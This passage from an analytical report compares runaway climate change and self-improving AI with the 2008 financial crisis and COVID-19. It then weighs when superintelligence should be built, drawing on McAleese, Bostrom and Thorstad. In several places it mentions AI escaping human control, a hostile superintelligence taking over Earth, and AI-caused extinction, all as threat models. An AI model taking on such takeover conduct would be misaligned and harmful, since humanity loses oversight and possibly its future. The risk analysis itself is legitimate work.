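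The value of *r* affects the risk of a sudden takeover much more than the risk of accumulating damage. If *r* is well below 1, AI is less likely to escape human control within months, but propaganda, cyberattacks and lost jobs could still weaken society over decades. Slow progress would give institutions more time to adapt.

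## Comparing both with financial crises and pandemics

Nobody has observed a modern society during runaway warming, or AI progress that sustains itself. Financial crises and pandemics have happened many times, so they indicate how much assessors can learn about a large shock from good data. Systemic risk is easiest to measure in finance, because many firms have come close to failure and stock prices reflect what investors think each firm is worth.

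### How losses spread in 2008

In the years before the crisis, American banks increasingly sold the mortgages they issued instead of keeping them until borrowers repaid. They bundled the loans into securities, which in theory spread the risk among many investors. But banks were among the most active buyers, so many ended up holding similar assets (Brunnermeier, 2009, *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008*). Rating agencies considered these assets safer than they were, partly because their models assumed that house prices in different regions would rarely fall together. US house prices had not fallen nationwide since the Second World War.

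The banks also depended on lenders who could withdraw their money quickly. Banks had set up off-balance-sheet investment funds that held long-term mortgages but raised much of their money through loans that lasted 90 days on average. Between 2000 and 2007, investment banks roughly doubled the share of their assets that they financed with overnight loans. When mortgage defaults rose in 2007, lenders could cut off a firm by not renewing its loans.

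Firms that lost money or funding had to sell assets, which spread the losses further. In an example from Brunnermeier, an investor buys $100 million of assets with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans. If the assets fall to $95 million, the investor has only $5 million of its own money left. To keep the same ratio of borrowing to assets, it must cut its holdings to $50 million by selling $45 million of assets while prices are low. The sale pushes prices down and forces other owners of the same assets to sell. Lenders also become more cautious after prices fall. If they want the investor to put up 20 per cent of the price instead of 10, its $5 million supports only $25 million of assets, and it has to sell $70 million.

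Fear of such losses can be enough to start a run. Suppose a fund holds $50 million in cash and $50 million in securities that would fetch only $30 million if sold quickly. Investors who leave early get their full share in cash, while those who stay may get 60 cents on the dollar. Investors therefore have reason to leave early even if the fund would be sound without a run. Bear Stearns, an investment bank, suffered a similar run in March 2008, when hedge funds withdrew the money they kept there. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, all the major investment banks bought insurance against one another's default because none of them knew which would fail next.

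Banks wrote off several hundred billion dollars of bad mortgages, but American shares lost about $8 trillion between October 2007 and October 2008. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates how much the banking system amplified the mortgage losses, since a housing slump would have hurt share prices even if banks had been healthy. Credit also became scarcer for companies and for state and local governments. A banking crisis can therefore change risks outside finance. For example, a city that cannot borrow may postpone its flood defences.

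### Measuring one bank's contribution

Banks commonly measure their own danger by value at risk, a loss that they expect to exceed only rarely, such as in one week out of a hundred. This figure does not reveal how much a bank's troubles would endanger others. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, propose a measure that does, at least statistically:

ΔCoVaR = the system's value at risk when the bank is in distress − the system's value at risk when the bank is in its normal (median) state

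Here a bank is "in distress" when it has a week so bad that it happens only one week in a hundred. Suppose that when Bank A is in its normal state, the financial system has a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 5 per cent of its value in a week. When Bank A is in distress, the system has a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 8 per cent. Bank A's contribution is the difference, 3 percentage points.

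To estimate these figures, Adrian and Brunnermeier use quantile regression, which fits a line to the extreme outcomes instead of the average ones:

system's extreme loss = α + β × bank's loss

With α at 5 per cent and β at 0.25, the line gives the example's 5 per cent when Bank A loses nothing in a normal week, and its 8 per cent when Bank A loses 12 per cent in a distressed one. Multiplying the contribution by the bank's market value allows comparisons between banks of different sizes. For example, 3 per cent is $3 billion for a $100 billion bank and $300 million for a $10 billion bank.

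The ΔCoVaR calculation closely resembles the test for a meta-risk, which compares another risk with and without M. But ΔCoVaR compares losses at a fixed probability, whereas the test usually compares the probabilities of a given harm.

When assessing either a firm or a risk, it matters which way the effect runs. A venture capital firm will probably do badly in a financial crisis, but its failure would hardly affect the financial system. A regulator who judged the firm by how it fares in a crisis would wrongly conclude that it was dangerous to the system. Similarly, war, drought and disease all make famine more likely, but this is evidence that famine is sensitive to other risks, not that it changes them.

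As in the trade agreement example, ΔCoVaR does not separate causation from correlation. If two banks own the same mortgages, they will get into trouble together even if neither harms the other. Adrian and Brunnermeier see some value in capturing this, because a hundred small banks with identical holdings can be as dangerous as one large bank. But a regulator cannot use the measure to tell whether rescuing Bank A would protect the rest, and Adrian and Brunnermeier advise against using it as a target or as the basis for a tax.

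A measure based on current prices can also be misleading when markets are calm, because firms tend to take on the most risk then. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore forecast each firm's future ΔCoVaR from features such as its size, its debts and its reliance on short-term funding. Their forecast from data up to the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the differences between firms during the crisis. This is useful for deciding which firms to watch, but it doesn't predict when a crisis will start. No one had the forecast in 2006, because the first version of the paper came out on 5 September 2008, ten days before Lehman's bankruptcy.

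### Why climate change and AI have no equivalent

The estimates use weekly share prices for 1,823 American financial firms between 1971 and 2013, a period with six recessions and several financial crises. Each firm needed at least 260 weeks of data to be included. Even in the longest record, which covers 2,209 weeks, the estimate of a one-in-a-hundred loss depends on only the 22 worst weeks.

Scientists have plenty of temperature readings, but no record of how modern food markets, armies and hospitals cope with runaway climate change, in which tipping points drive up global temperatures. They can study parts of the problem, for example by comparing violence in hot and normal years, but they have only one planet and can't observe it both with and without runaway climate change.

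Self-improving AI has the same problem and two more. Researchers replace the tests they use to measure AI every few years as models outgrow them, so a long, consistent record is hard to build. Many of the outcomes that matter also have no equivalent of a bank's share price, which investors update every trading day. Nobody can observe the weekly probability of an engineered pandemic, for example. Any figure like ΔCoVaR for either risk would therefore come from a model or expert judgement.

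### What COVID-19 did to other risks

COVID-19 is harder to study than a bank failure because it reached almost every country at about the same time, which left few unaffected places for comparison. Researchers can still compare people before and after a lockdown, or places where the disease and the restrictions arrived at different times.

The best evidence is about schooling. *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement* (Di Pietro, 2023) combined the results of many studies and found an average loss of about 0.19 standard deviations. If test scores follow a bell curve, this would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. The loss is roughly the same as when disasters such as Hurricane Katrina disrupted schooling, but COVID-19 affected far more students. A review, *The Impact of School Closures on Learning and Mental Health of Children* (Mazrekaj and De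 Witte, 2023), found that children's mental health also got worse.

The International Monetary Fund reported that the combined debt of governments, companies and households also rose in 2020, by 28 percentage points to 256 per cent of the world's output. The ratio rose partly because output fell. A country with more debt usually has less room to borrow in the next emergency, but it might have been worse off if it had let sound businesses fail.

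The effect of Covid-19 on armed conflict varied by region. A pandemic could cause fighting by damaging the economy and distracting the government, or it could keep fighters at home. Mehrl and Thurner (2021), in *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*, compared the spread of the disease and the timing of lockdowns with reports of battles. They found no overall effect worldwide in the short term. However, lockdowns increased conflict in the Middle East, and fighting decreased in Southeast Asia and the Caucasus as the disease spread. An assessor who looked only at the global average would have missed these regional changes.

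Other research on conflict is less reliable. *When Covid‐19 meets conflict* reports that protests and riots decreased early in the pandemic and that later studies seemed to find an overall rise in conflict, but it warns that a link between the pandemic and conflict is difficult to establish. According to *Exploring the worldwide impact of COVID-19 on conflict risk under climate change*, most studies only describe trends and may leave out other influences, such as the climate. More than 170 countries also endorsed a United Nations appeal for a global ceasefire, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the disease from those of diplomacy.

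Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, lockdowns increased trust in government in Western Europe. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol et al., 2021) found this by comparing people who answered a survey just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after. The increase may not have lasted. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka, 2020) studied earlier epidemics and found that people who lived through one between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in political institutions for years afterwards. The effect came mostly from countries with weak governments.

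Some apparent benefits are also hard to interpret. *The Impact of COVID-19 School Closure on Child and Adolescent Health* (Chaabane, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten early studies and found that children's hospital admissions and emergency visits fell while schools were closed. Children may have had fewer infections and accidents, but parents may have avoided hospitals even when their children needed care. Some children also lost the meals and health services their schools provided.

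### How well experts foresaw these effects

Experts predicted the social effects of COVID-19 badly, even after the pandemic had begun. In the spring of 2020, researchers asked 717 behavioural scientists and 394 other Americans how it would change society. *Behavioral scientists and laypeople misestimate societal effects of COVID-19* reports that the scientists did no better than the others. Participants misjudged the size of the changes by more than 20 per cent, and fewer than half got the direction right. Six months later, scientists and other Americans were also equally inaccurate about what had changed.

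The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, made the task easier for experts. It gave 86 teams past data and asked them to forecast measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias for each month of a year. Overall, social scientists' forecasts were still no more accurate than those from the general public or simple statistics, according to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts*.

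These results are about attitudes and well-being, which are unusually hard to predict. Teachers could have guessed that closing schools would reduce learning, because the connection is direct. Effects that depend on how millions of people react are probably harder to foresee, and many of the feared effects of climate change and AI depend on this. Forecasters of self-improving AI also have less evidence than the COVID-19 forecasters had, because the shock has not started and there are few data on similar past shocks.

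### The four risks compared

The table compares the four risks on the features that matter most for assessing or governing them. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in this report, and some of those for AI could change quickly.

| | Runaway climate change | Self-improving AI | Financial crisis | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction of effect on other risks** | Mostly harmful: it damages harvests and drains budgets | Either way: it could speed up both weapons and cures | Mostly harmful: it cuts credit, jobs and tax revenue | Mostly harmful, but mixed for conflict |
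| **Breadth** | Very wide: food, disease, migration and government capacity | Possibly the widest: anything that new technology can change | Wide within the economy, less direct outside it | Wide: health, schooling, work and public budgets |
| **Speed** | Mostly decades to centuries, though some systems could tip in about ten years | Months or years if progress sustains itself, otherwise decades | Days to months, after years of growing debt | Weeks to months |
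| **Reversibility** | Very low: lost ice sheets would take millennia to regrow | Unknown, but very low if people lose control | Fairly high: banks and markets usually recover within years | Mixed: outbreaks end, but deaths are permanent and lost schooling can last |
| **Warning signs** | Many, though the exact tipping points are uncertain | Few and disputed, and companies can keep their best systems private | Some, such as high debt, but calm markets can hide the danger | Good once doctors detect an outbreak, poor before |
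| **Actors able to stop it** | Dozens of large emitters, acting together | A few leading companies and their governments, for now | A few central banks and finance ministries | Perhaps one government at the start, nearly all of them later |
| **Quality of evidence** | Strong on warming, moderate on crops, weak on wars and cascades | Weak: mostly surveys, models and company reports | Strong: long price records and several crises | Moderate: one well-studied recent case and some older ones |

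AI's effects on other risks are easy to underestimate because they could go in either direction. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 2 per cent, and AI is equally likely to lower it to 1 per cent or raise it to 3 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, so AI appears to make no difference. But a pandemic would be three times as likely in the bad case as in the good one, and a government might be able to influence which case occurs. The direction of climate change's effects is less uncertain, so the main question is usually how large the harm will be.

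Climate change also allows more time to correct mistakes. If a country builds a sea wall too low, it may have decades to raise it. If AI progress became self-sustaining, a government could spend a year drafting a rule for systems that were obsolete by the time the rule took effect. Fast-moving risks can still be manageable, though. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, expanded its balance sheet from $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion between November 2007 and December 2008. It could act quickly because it already had the staff, money and legal powers. No institution has comparable powers over AI research.

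AI may not be easier to stop than climate change, even though only a few companies lead AI research, because partial cooperation may not be enough. If half the world's emitters cut their emissions, the planet would warm less than it otherwise would, even if the other half did nothing. If all but one of the leading AI companies paused, the last could still start an intelligence explosion, though perhaps later. In a financial crisis, by contrast, one central bank willing to lend may be enough to end a run.

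Warning signs help only if someone has a reason to act on them. By early 2007 many observers worried about a credit bubble, but a bank that stopped lending while its rivals continued would have lost business to them. That July, Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". AI companies can face similar pressure if they slow down while their competitors do not.

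### Katzenstein on risk and uncertainty

*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (Katzenstein, 2025) is one of the few direct comparisons of climate change and AI. Katzenstein, a political scientist at Cornell University, distinguishes a "small world", where people can calculate risks, from a "large world", where they cannot assign reliable probabilities. He argues that climate change and AI each belong to both. For example, climate models are good at predicting how greenhouse gases affect temperature, but they cannot predict how people will respond.

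His best example is geothermal energy. Oil and gas companies developed fracking to get more fuel out of rock, which added to global warming. Engineers then found that similar methods could reach hot water deep underground and produce clean power. Government spending after the 2008 financial crisis paid for some of the early work. Fracking and the financial crisis therefore helped to create a possible remedy for climate change, and adding up the expected harms of each would not have revealed this.

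Katzenstein finds AI's effect on the climate equally hard to predict. He cites an estimate that adding ChatGPT to 9 billion daily web searches would use 10 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a suggestion that AI could cut the carbon emissions of houses by up to 40 per cent, and concludes that the overall effect is impossible to gauge. This conclusion is too strong for existing tools, whose effect on warming would be tiny even if they achieved all their potential savings. It fits self-improving AI much better, because the effect on energy could be far larger in either direction.

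The comparison also makes the two risks seem more alike than they are. The IPCC's whole range for climate sensitivity is below the point at which feedbacks would cause runaway warming, whereas estimates of *r*, the strength of the feedback in AI research, fall on both sides of the corresponding threshold. Climate scientists disagree mostly about how much warming to expect, while AI researchers still disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down.

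Katzenstein describes himself as a layperson on climate science, and his account of AI contains mistakes, such as attributing the image generator DALL-E 2 to Google instead of OpenAI. These mistakes don't affect his argument that probabilities can give a false sense of precision. But refusing to estimate probabilities also causes problems, because a government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each risk.

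### Murray's claim that only two risks matter

Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, goes further and claims that climate change and AI are the only two risks that matter this century. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, a survey of solar storms, super-volcanoes, pandemics and misaligned AI, supports the part of his claim about AI. It concludes that AI is probably the most dangerous of the four and the hardest to predict, and suggests that AI could also reduce other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But Murray's claim is hard to defend if taken literally, because the survey also finds that all four have a non-trivial chance of causing a catastrophe far larger than the 2008 crisis or COVID-19. AI would not reduce the chance of a super-eruption either, though it might help people prepare for one.

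Ord's estimates also weaken the case for including climate change and leaving out everything else. He puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 1 in 30, more than 30 times his figure for climate change. He thinks great-power war adds 17 times as much risk as climate change, and it too acts mainly by changing other risks. Climate change would look more important on a list of likely causes of death and poverty, but so would ordinary pandemics. Katzenstein complains that people discuss climate change as if there were no threat of nuclear war, and the same objection applies to Murray's list.

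The weaker claim that other risks matter, but that their danger will depend largely on what happens with climate change and AI, is more plausible. One can test it for each risk by asking how much of the danger would remain without the meta-risk. In the worked example with three risks, M raised the probability of R1 from 2 to 2.8 per cent. Preventing M would therefore leave 71 per cent of the risk, so R1 would still need its own attention.

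Engineered pandemics support Murray's argument better. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic would be five times as high if AI could match top virologists, so AI would then account for 80 per cent of the risk. But they also thought safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the increase. The DNA checks would work against any attacker who has to order DNA, with or without AI, so working only on the meta-risk would be a mistake even here.

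## Revaluing the other risks once a meta-risk is counted

The value of saving the Amazon rainforest depends partly on what happens with AI, even if AI never affects the forest itself. So after tracing a meta-risk's physical effects, an assessor also has to revalue the risks it doesn't physically affect.

### State risks and transition risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, which he called step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. If the annual risk is *h*, the total risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. For instance, a 0.1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war comes to 4.9 per cent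 over 50 years and 9.5 per cent over a century.

The world faces a transition risk only once, when it passes from one condition to another. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The size of this risk depends mainly on how well people have prepared, not on how long the transition takes. A transition risk may therefore be a reason to hurry or to wait, whereas state risks are a reason to leave the vulnerable condition quickly.

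Some dangers are both transition risks and state risks. Inventing nuclear weapons was a transition risk, and living with them has been a state risk ever since. AI could follow the same pattern if many people became able to build a superintelligence, because each new one might go wrong.

The distinction leads to an argument for building superintelligence early. A safe superintelligence might remove many other risks, for example by deflecting asteroids or countering engineered diseases. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity when it arrives, and another new technology has an 8 per cent chance. Suppose also that a safe AI would remove the second danger. If AI comes first, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving both. If the other technology comes first, the chance is 92 per cent of 90 per cent, or 82.8 per cent.

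Building AI first raises humanity's chance of survival by 7.2 percentage points, but only if AI is equally dangerous in either order. If building it first left less time for safety research and raised its risk to 18 per cent, the chance of survival would be only 82 per cent, slightly lower than if AI had come later.

### What a year's delay is worth

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to quantify this choice. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is between the roughly 90 per cent he would expect without any safety research and Ord's 10 per cent, which assumes a serious effort over the century. He also guessed that researchers would need about 50 years to make AI safe, so each year of work would cut the risk by about 1 percentage point.

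Waiting a year for safer AI also means facing every other risk for another year. McAleese took the size of those risks from Ord.

| Other risks counted | Existential risk added by one year's delay |
|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.0001 percentage points |
| All state risks, including nuclear war and climate change | 0.003 points |
| State risks and other new technologies | about 0.09 points |

The last row includes a risk of about 8 per cent from engineered pandemics and other future technologies, spread evenly over the century. McAleese does not spread the risk this way and warns that it could be as large as the risk from AI.

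On these figures, each year of delay lowers total risk, because it removes 1 point of AI risk and adds at most 0.09 points of other risk. McAleese concludes that speeding up AI would make sense only if each year without it added more than about 1 point of other risk. The threshold is actually higher at first, at almost 2 per cent, because launching now gives a 50 per cent chance of survival, while launching next year gives a 51 per cent chance if humanity lasts that long.

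But the conclusion depends on the guess of 1 point a year. McAleese argues that a guess within a factor of ten is good enough because the risks differ so much in size. That is true for natural disasters, where waiting removes 10,000 times as much risk as it adds. But once other technologies are counted, if the guess were ten times too high, waiting would remove 0.1 points of risk a year and add 0.09. The timing of the other risks matters too. If the whole 8 per cent fell within four years, perhaps because tools for engineering pathogens suddenly became cheap, those risks would average about 2 points a year, and it could be worth hurrying to have a safe AI before then.

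A year of delay does not guarantee a year of progress either. McAleese notes that computer chips would keep getting cheaper, so more groups, including some with no safety staff, could afford to build a superintelligence. Relations between the great powers could also worsen, making it harder to agree on precautions. If his schedule had held, AI risk would have fallen to 46 per cent by 2026, but nobody can measure it accurately enough to check.

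McAleese prefers to change the order in which technologies arrive without bringing AI forward. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as vaccines and AI safety research. This avoids the trade-off in principle, but it requires governments to agree on which technologies are dangerous and to restrain all of them at once.

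### Counting the people alive today

McAleese's calculation is about the survival of humanity. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would give people alive today the longest lives, and finds a much stronger case for moving quickly. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

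People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. If superintelligence made that possible, launching it now rather than never would increase their expected years of life as long as the chance of universal death were below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is roughly 40.

When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is:

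delay = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *s*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the AI risk today and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual chance of death is *m* before superintelligence and *n* afterwards. Suppose *p* is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so *s* is about 0.105. With *m* at 1/40 and *n* at 1/1,400, the best delay is 9.4 years.

The same formula gives the best delay for humanity's survival if *m* is the annual risk of extinction from other causes (about 0.0009 on the figures above) and a safe AI reduces that risk to zero. That delay is about 39 years. The table also shows the result for McAleese's assumption of steady progress.

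| Effect of safety work on a 50% AI risk | Best delay for humanity's survival | Best delay for the life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 1 percentage point a year | 50 years | none |
| Removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year | about 39 years | about 9 years |

With McAleese's own guesses, the answer can change from waiting half a century to launching immediately, depending on whether the goal takes into account deaths during the wait. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent, a relative improvement of 2 per cent, but about 2.5 per cent of the people alive today would die in that year.

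Bostrom's result depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk, when the choice is to build it now or never, would drop from 97 to 33 per cent. His analysis also leaves out future generations. In a 2003 paper that counted them, he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

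Critics find the omission alarming. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in the paper's online discussion defends its narrow focus, arguing that the interests of existing people may be one part of a fuller ethical view and that it helps to study the parts separately. That is a fair defence of the method, but a government that also cares about future generations can't rely on the model to choose a launch date.

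Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing superintelligence quickly, then often pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that interval, because researchers could then test the real system. A pause could backfire, for example if military projects were exempt or work moved to less careful countries. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. Safety techniques might therefore encourage some developers to launch sooner instead of making the launch safer.

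### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

It seems obvious that the more dangerous this century is, the more valuable it is to make it safer. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this can be wrong. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and nothing has value after extinction. Call the risk *r*, which here has nothing to do with the feedback in AI research. The expected value of the future is:

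*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Suppose a government cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, and later risks stay the same. Humanity becomes 2 percentage points more likely to survive the century. Survival is worth five centuries, the present one and an expected four more, so the gain is 2 per cent of five, or 0.1 of a century. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the risk is. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

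If removing one percentage point of risk costs the same in a dangerous world as in a safe one, a higher estimate of the risk weakens the case for reducing it. Removing one point is worth 0.05 of a century when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5 of a century when it is 2 per cent.

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Suppose the high risk lasts for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level, *l*, for ever. The value of cutting this century's risk is then:

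*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *l*)/*l*

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period and is never more than *fv*. The second is the benefit of being more likely to reach the safe period. The table gives the total, in centuries, for a government that cuts a 20 per cent risk by a tenth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
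|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The same reduction in risk is worth 0.1 centuries if the danger never ends and 200 centuries if it ends after this century. This 2,000-fold difference applies to preventing any catastrophe that would end humanity, including those unrelated to AI. If AI would bring lasting safety, preventing an extinction-level pandemic before then becomes far more valuable. If runaway climate change kept the world unstable and extended the danger from one century to five, the value would fall from 200 centuries to 82.

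AI's own danger matters less in this calculation. If AI had a 50 per cent chance of destroying humanity at the end of the century and otherwise made humanity safe, preventing an earlier catastrophe would still be worth about 100 centuries.

Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly increases the value of reducing risk now. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of ending the danger after this century, and the risk otherwise stays at 20 per cent, the reduction is worth about 2.1 centuries, roughly 95 per cent of which comes from the 1 per cent chance. Some philosophers distrust reasoning in which unlikely but enormous benefits outweigh all other considerations, so an assessor should report how much of the value depends on such benefits.

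### Whether the dangerous period will end

One reply to Thorstad is that later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people will live better lives. He shows that such growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but often not by much. At a risk of 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.5 of a century if value grows by the same amount each century, and 4.5 centuries if the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times the first. If humanity spread through space in every direction and value grew with the volume it occupied, the cut would be worth 60.5 centuries. Thorstad doubts that this will happen, partly because forecasts suggest that the population will shrink.

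Another reply is that good institutions could reduce risk for longer than a century. But even cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, in every future century would be worth only 0.56 of a century, because the expected future would still be short. The case for very large benefits therefore depends mainly on whether the danger will end.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad answers that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk far enough. A united world government would have 20 times as many citizens to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, so it might care 20 times as much about extinction. The ratio is smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent. But risk would have to fall 2,000-fold to reach the last column of the table.

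Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a more detailed mechanism. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in the model risk comes from consumption, whereas the largest risks come from new technology, and that some safety technologies are themselves dangerous. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. A comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that the key assumption is how quickly safety research reduces risk. There is no long record from which to estimate this rate for engineered pandemics or AI.

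Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony could resist a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) disputes Thorstad's dismissal of space settlement but agrees that humanity probably needs some "game-changer" to survive in the long run.

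AI may be the most plausible candidate, but Thorstad leaves it out because it raises too many questions for one paper. Bostrom has suggested that AI could put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. That authority might stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon, but it might also impose a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe.

It would also have to be extremely reliable, because a risk of 0.01 per cent a century means that humanity would last a million years on average. If AI only reduced the risk to 1 per cent a century, the value in the table's first row would be 2 centuries instead of 200. And if self-improving AI kept leading to new weapons that no authority could control, the dangerous period could last much longer than without AI. An assessor can't rule out any row of the table, so it is better to report the range than to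 choose one row.

Thorstad does not conclude that preventing extinction is worthless. Some measures may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them, whatever happens in later centuries.

### Testing "AI will solve climate change"

The prospect of safe AI makes surviving until it arrives more valuable, but makes preventing damage that AI could later avoid or repair less valuable. Most climate damage is damage that AI could later avoid or repair, because it would be slow and, though severe, would not end humanity.

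Let *q* be the chance that AI makes late-century climate damage irrelevant, either by solving the problem or by causing human extinction first. Climate action whose benefits come late in the century then keeps 1 − *q* of its value, or 70 per cent if *q* is 30 per cent.

Counting the risk from AI reduces only the benefits that would arrive after AI could make a difference. Suppose cutting emissions produces 40 per cent of its benefits before then, for example through cleaner air and fewer heatwaves. If 70 per cent of the later benefits remain, the programme keeps 82 per cent of the total (40 + 0.7 × 60). A sea wall built for the conditions of 2100 might keep little more than 70 per cent of its benefits, while a heatwave warning system that starts work next summer would keep nearly all of them.

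This is rarely enough to change which programme is best. If climate action would otherwise do twice as much good per dollar as the best alternative, and the alternative keeps its full value, the alternative is better only when *q* exceeds 50 per cent. If the two are nearly equal, even a small *q* can change which is better.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence with the right goals could help humanity deal with its other great dangers. If so, making AI safe would also help with climate change, but not vice versa.

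The argument is a good reason to work on AI safety, but not to delay climate action. For AI to solve climate change, four things have to happen in turn. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives by 2050, a 75 per cent chance that it is safe, an 80 per cent chance that it finds a cheap remedy, and a 60 per cent chance that people deploy the remedy in time. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all four is only 29 per cent.

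The last step is easy to overlook because it depends on factories, power lines and governments as well as intelligence. Some damage may also be impossible to undo. Coral reefs may stop functioning within a decade, and a species that dies out before AI can help may be lost for good. Slower changes, such as melting ice sheets, leave more time for AI to help, so AI reduces the value of preventing them more than it does for faster changes.

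The formula also assumes that AI either makes climate damage irrelevant or leaves its importance unchanged. AI could make the damage more important by increasing emissions, or by giving humanity a long future in which the losses would still matter. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI makes the damage irrelevant, a 20 per cent chance that it doubles its importance and a 50 per cent chance that it changes nothing. Late-century climate action then keeps 90 per cent of its value, rather than the 70 per cent given by the formula.

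### Testing "AI risk makes the rest irrelevant"

A more pessimistic argument is that other risks hardly matter because AI will probably kill everyone first. If AI has a chance *d* of causing extinction in a given year, the benefits of reducing other risks keep their full value before that year and a fraction 1 − *d* of it afterwards. That fraction is 90 per cent with Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for *d*, and half with McAleese's estimate of 50 per cent.

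Other risks would become almost irrelevant only if AI were almost certain to cause extinction, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Even then, a mosquito net that prevents a child from dying of malaria next year would still be valuable. Someone 95 per cent sure that AI would kill everyone in 2040 should discount the benefits a sea wall would bring in 2100 by 95 per cent, but should not discount the benefits of the net before 2040.

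Some work on other risks would also make AI safer. McAleese argues that war and severe climate change could damage the cooperation needed to slow or control AI. A treaty that reduced tension between great powers might therefore gain value as AI became more dangerous, even if its purpose had nothing to do with AI.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject the claim that other problems should come before AI safety. They say that AI safety is not an "either-or" issue, because safe AI could help solve the other problems. The goals are compatible, but a government that spends a million dollars on AI safety cannot spend the same million on vaccines, so it still has to compare how much good each would do. The size of the AI risk alone doesn't settle this comparison, because the extra money might do very little to reduce that risk.

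In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse offer a more careful way to decide what can wait. They argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing governments to make decisions in rapid succession about new weapons, the concentration of power and the treatment of digital minds. Advanced AI might help with some of these decisions, but people cannot leave them all to it, because some will come too early or be too hard to reverse.

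An older risk can be left for self-improving AI to solve only if its worst harm would come after that AI arrives, the damage would still be reversible then, and those who control the AI would choose to fix it. Sea-level rise in 2200 may meet all three conditions. An engineered pandemic in 2030 fails the first, and if it killed enough people, no later technology could repair the damage.

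## Estimating effects that nobody has observed

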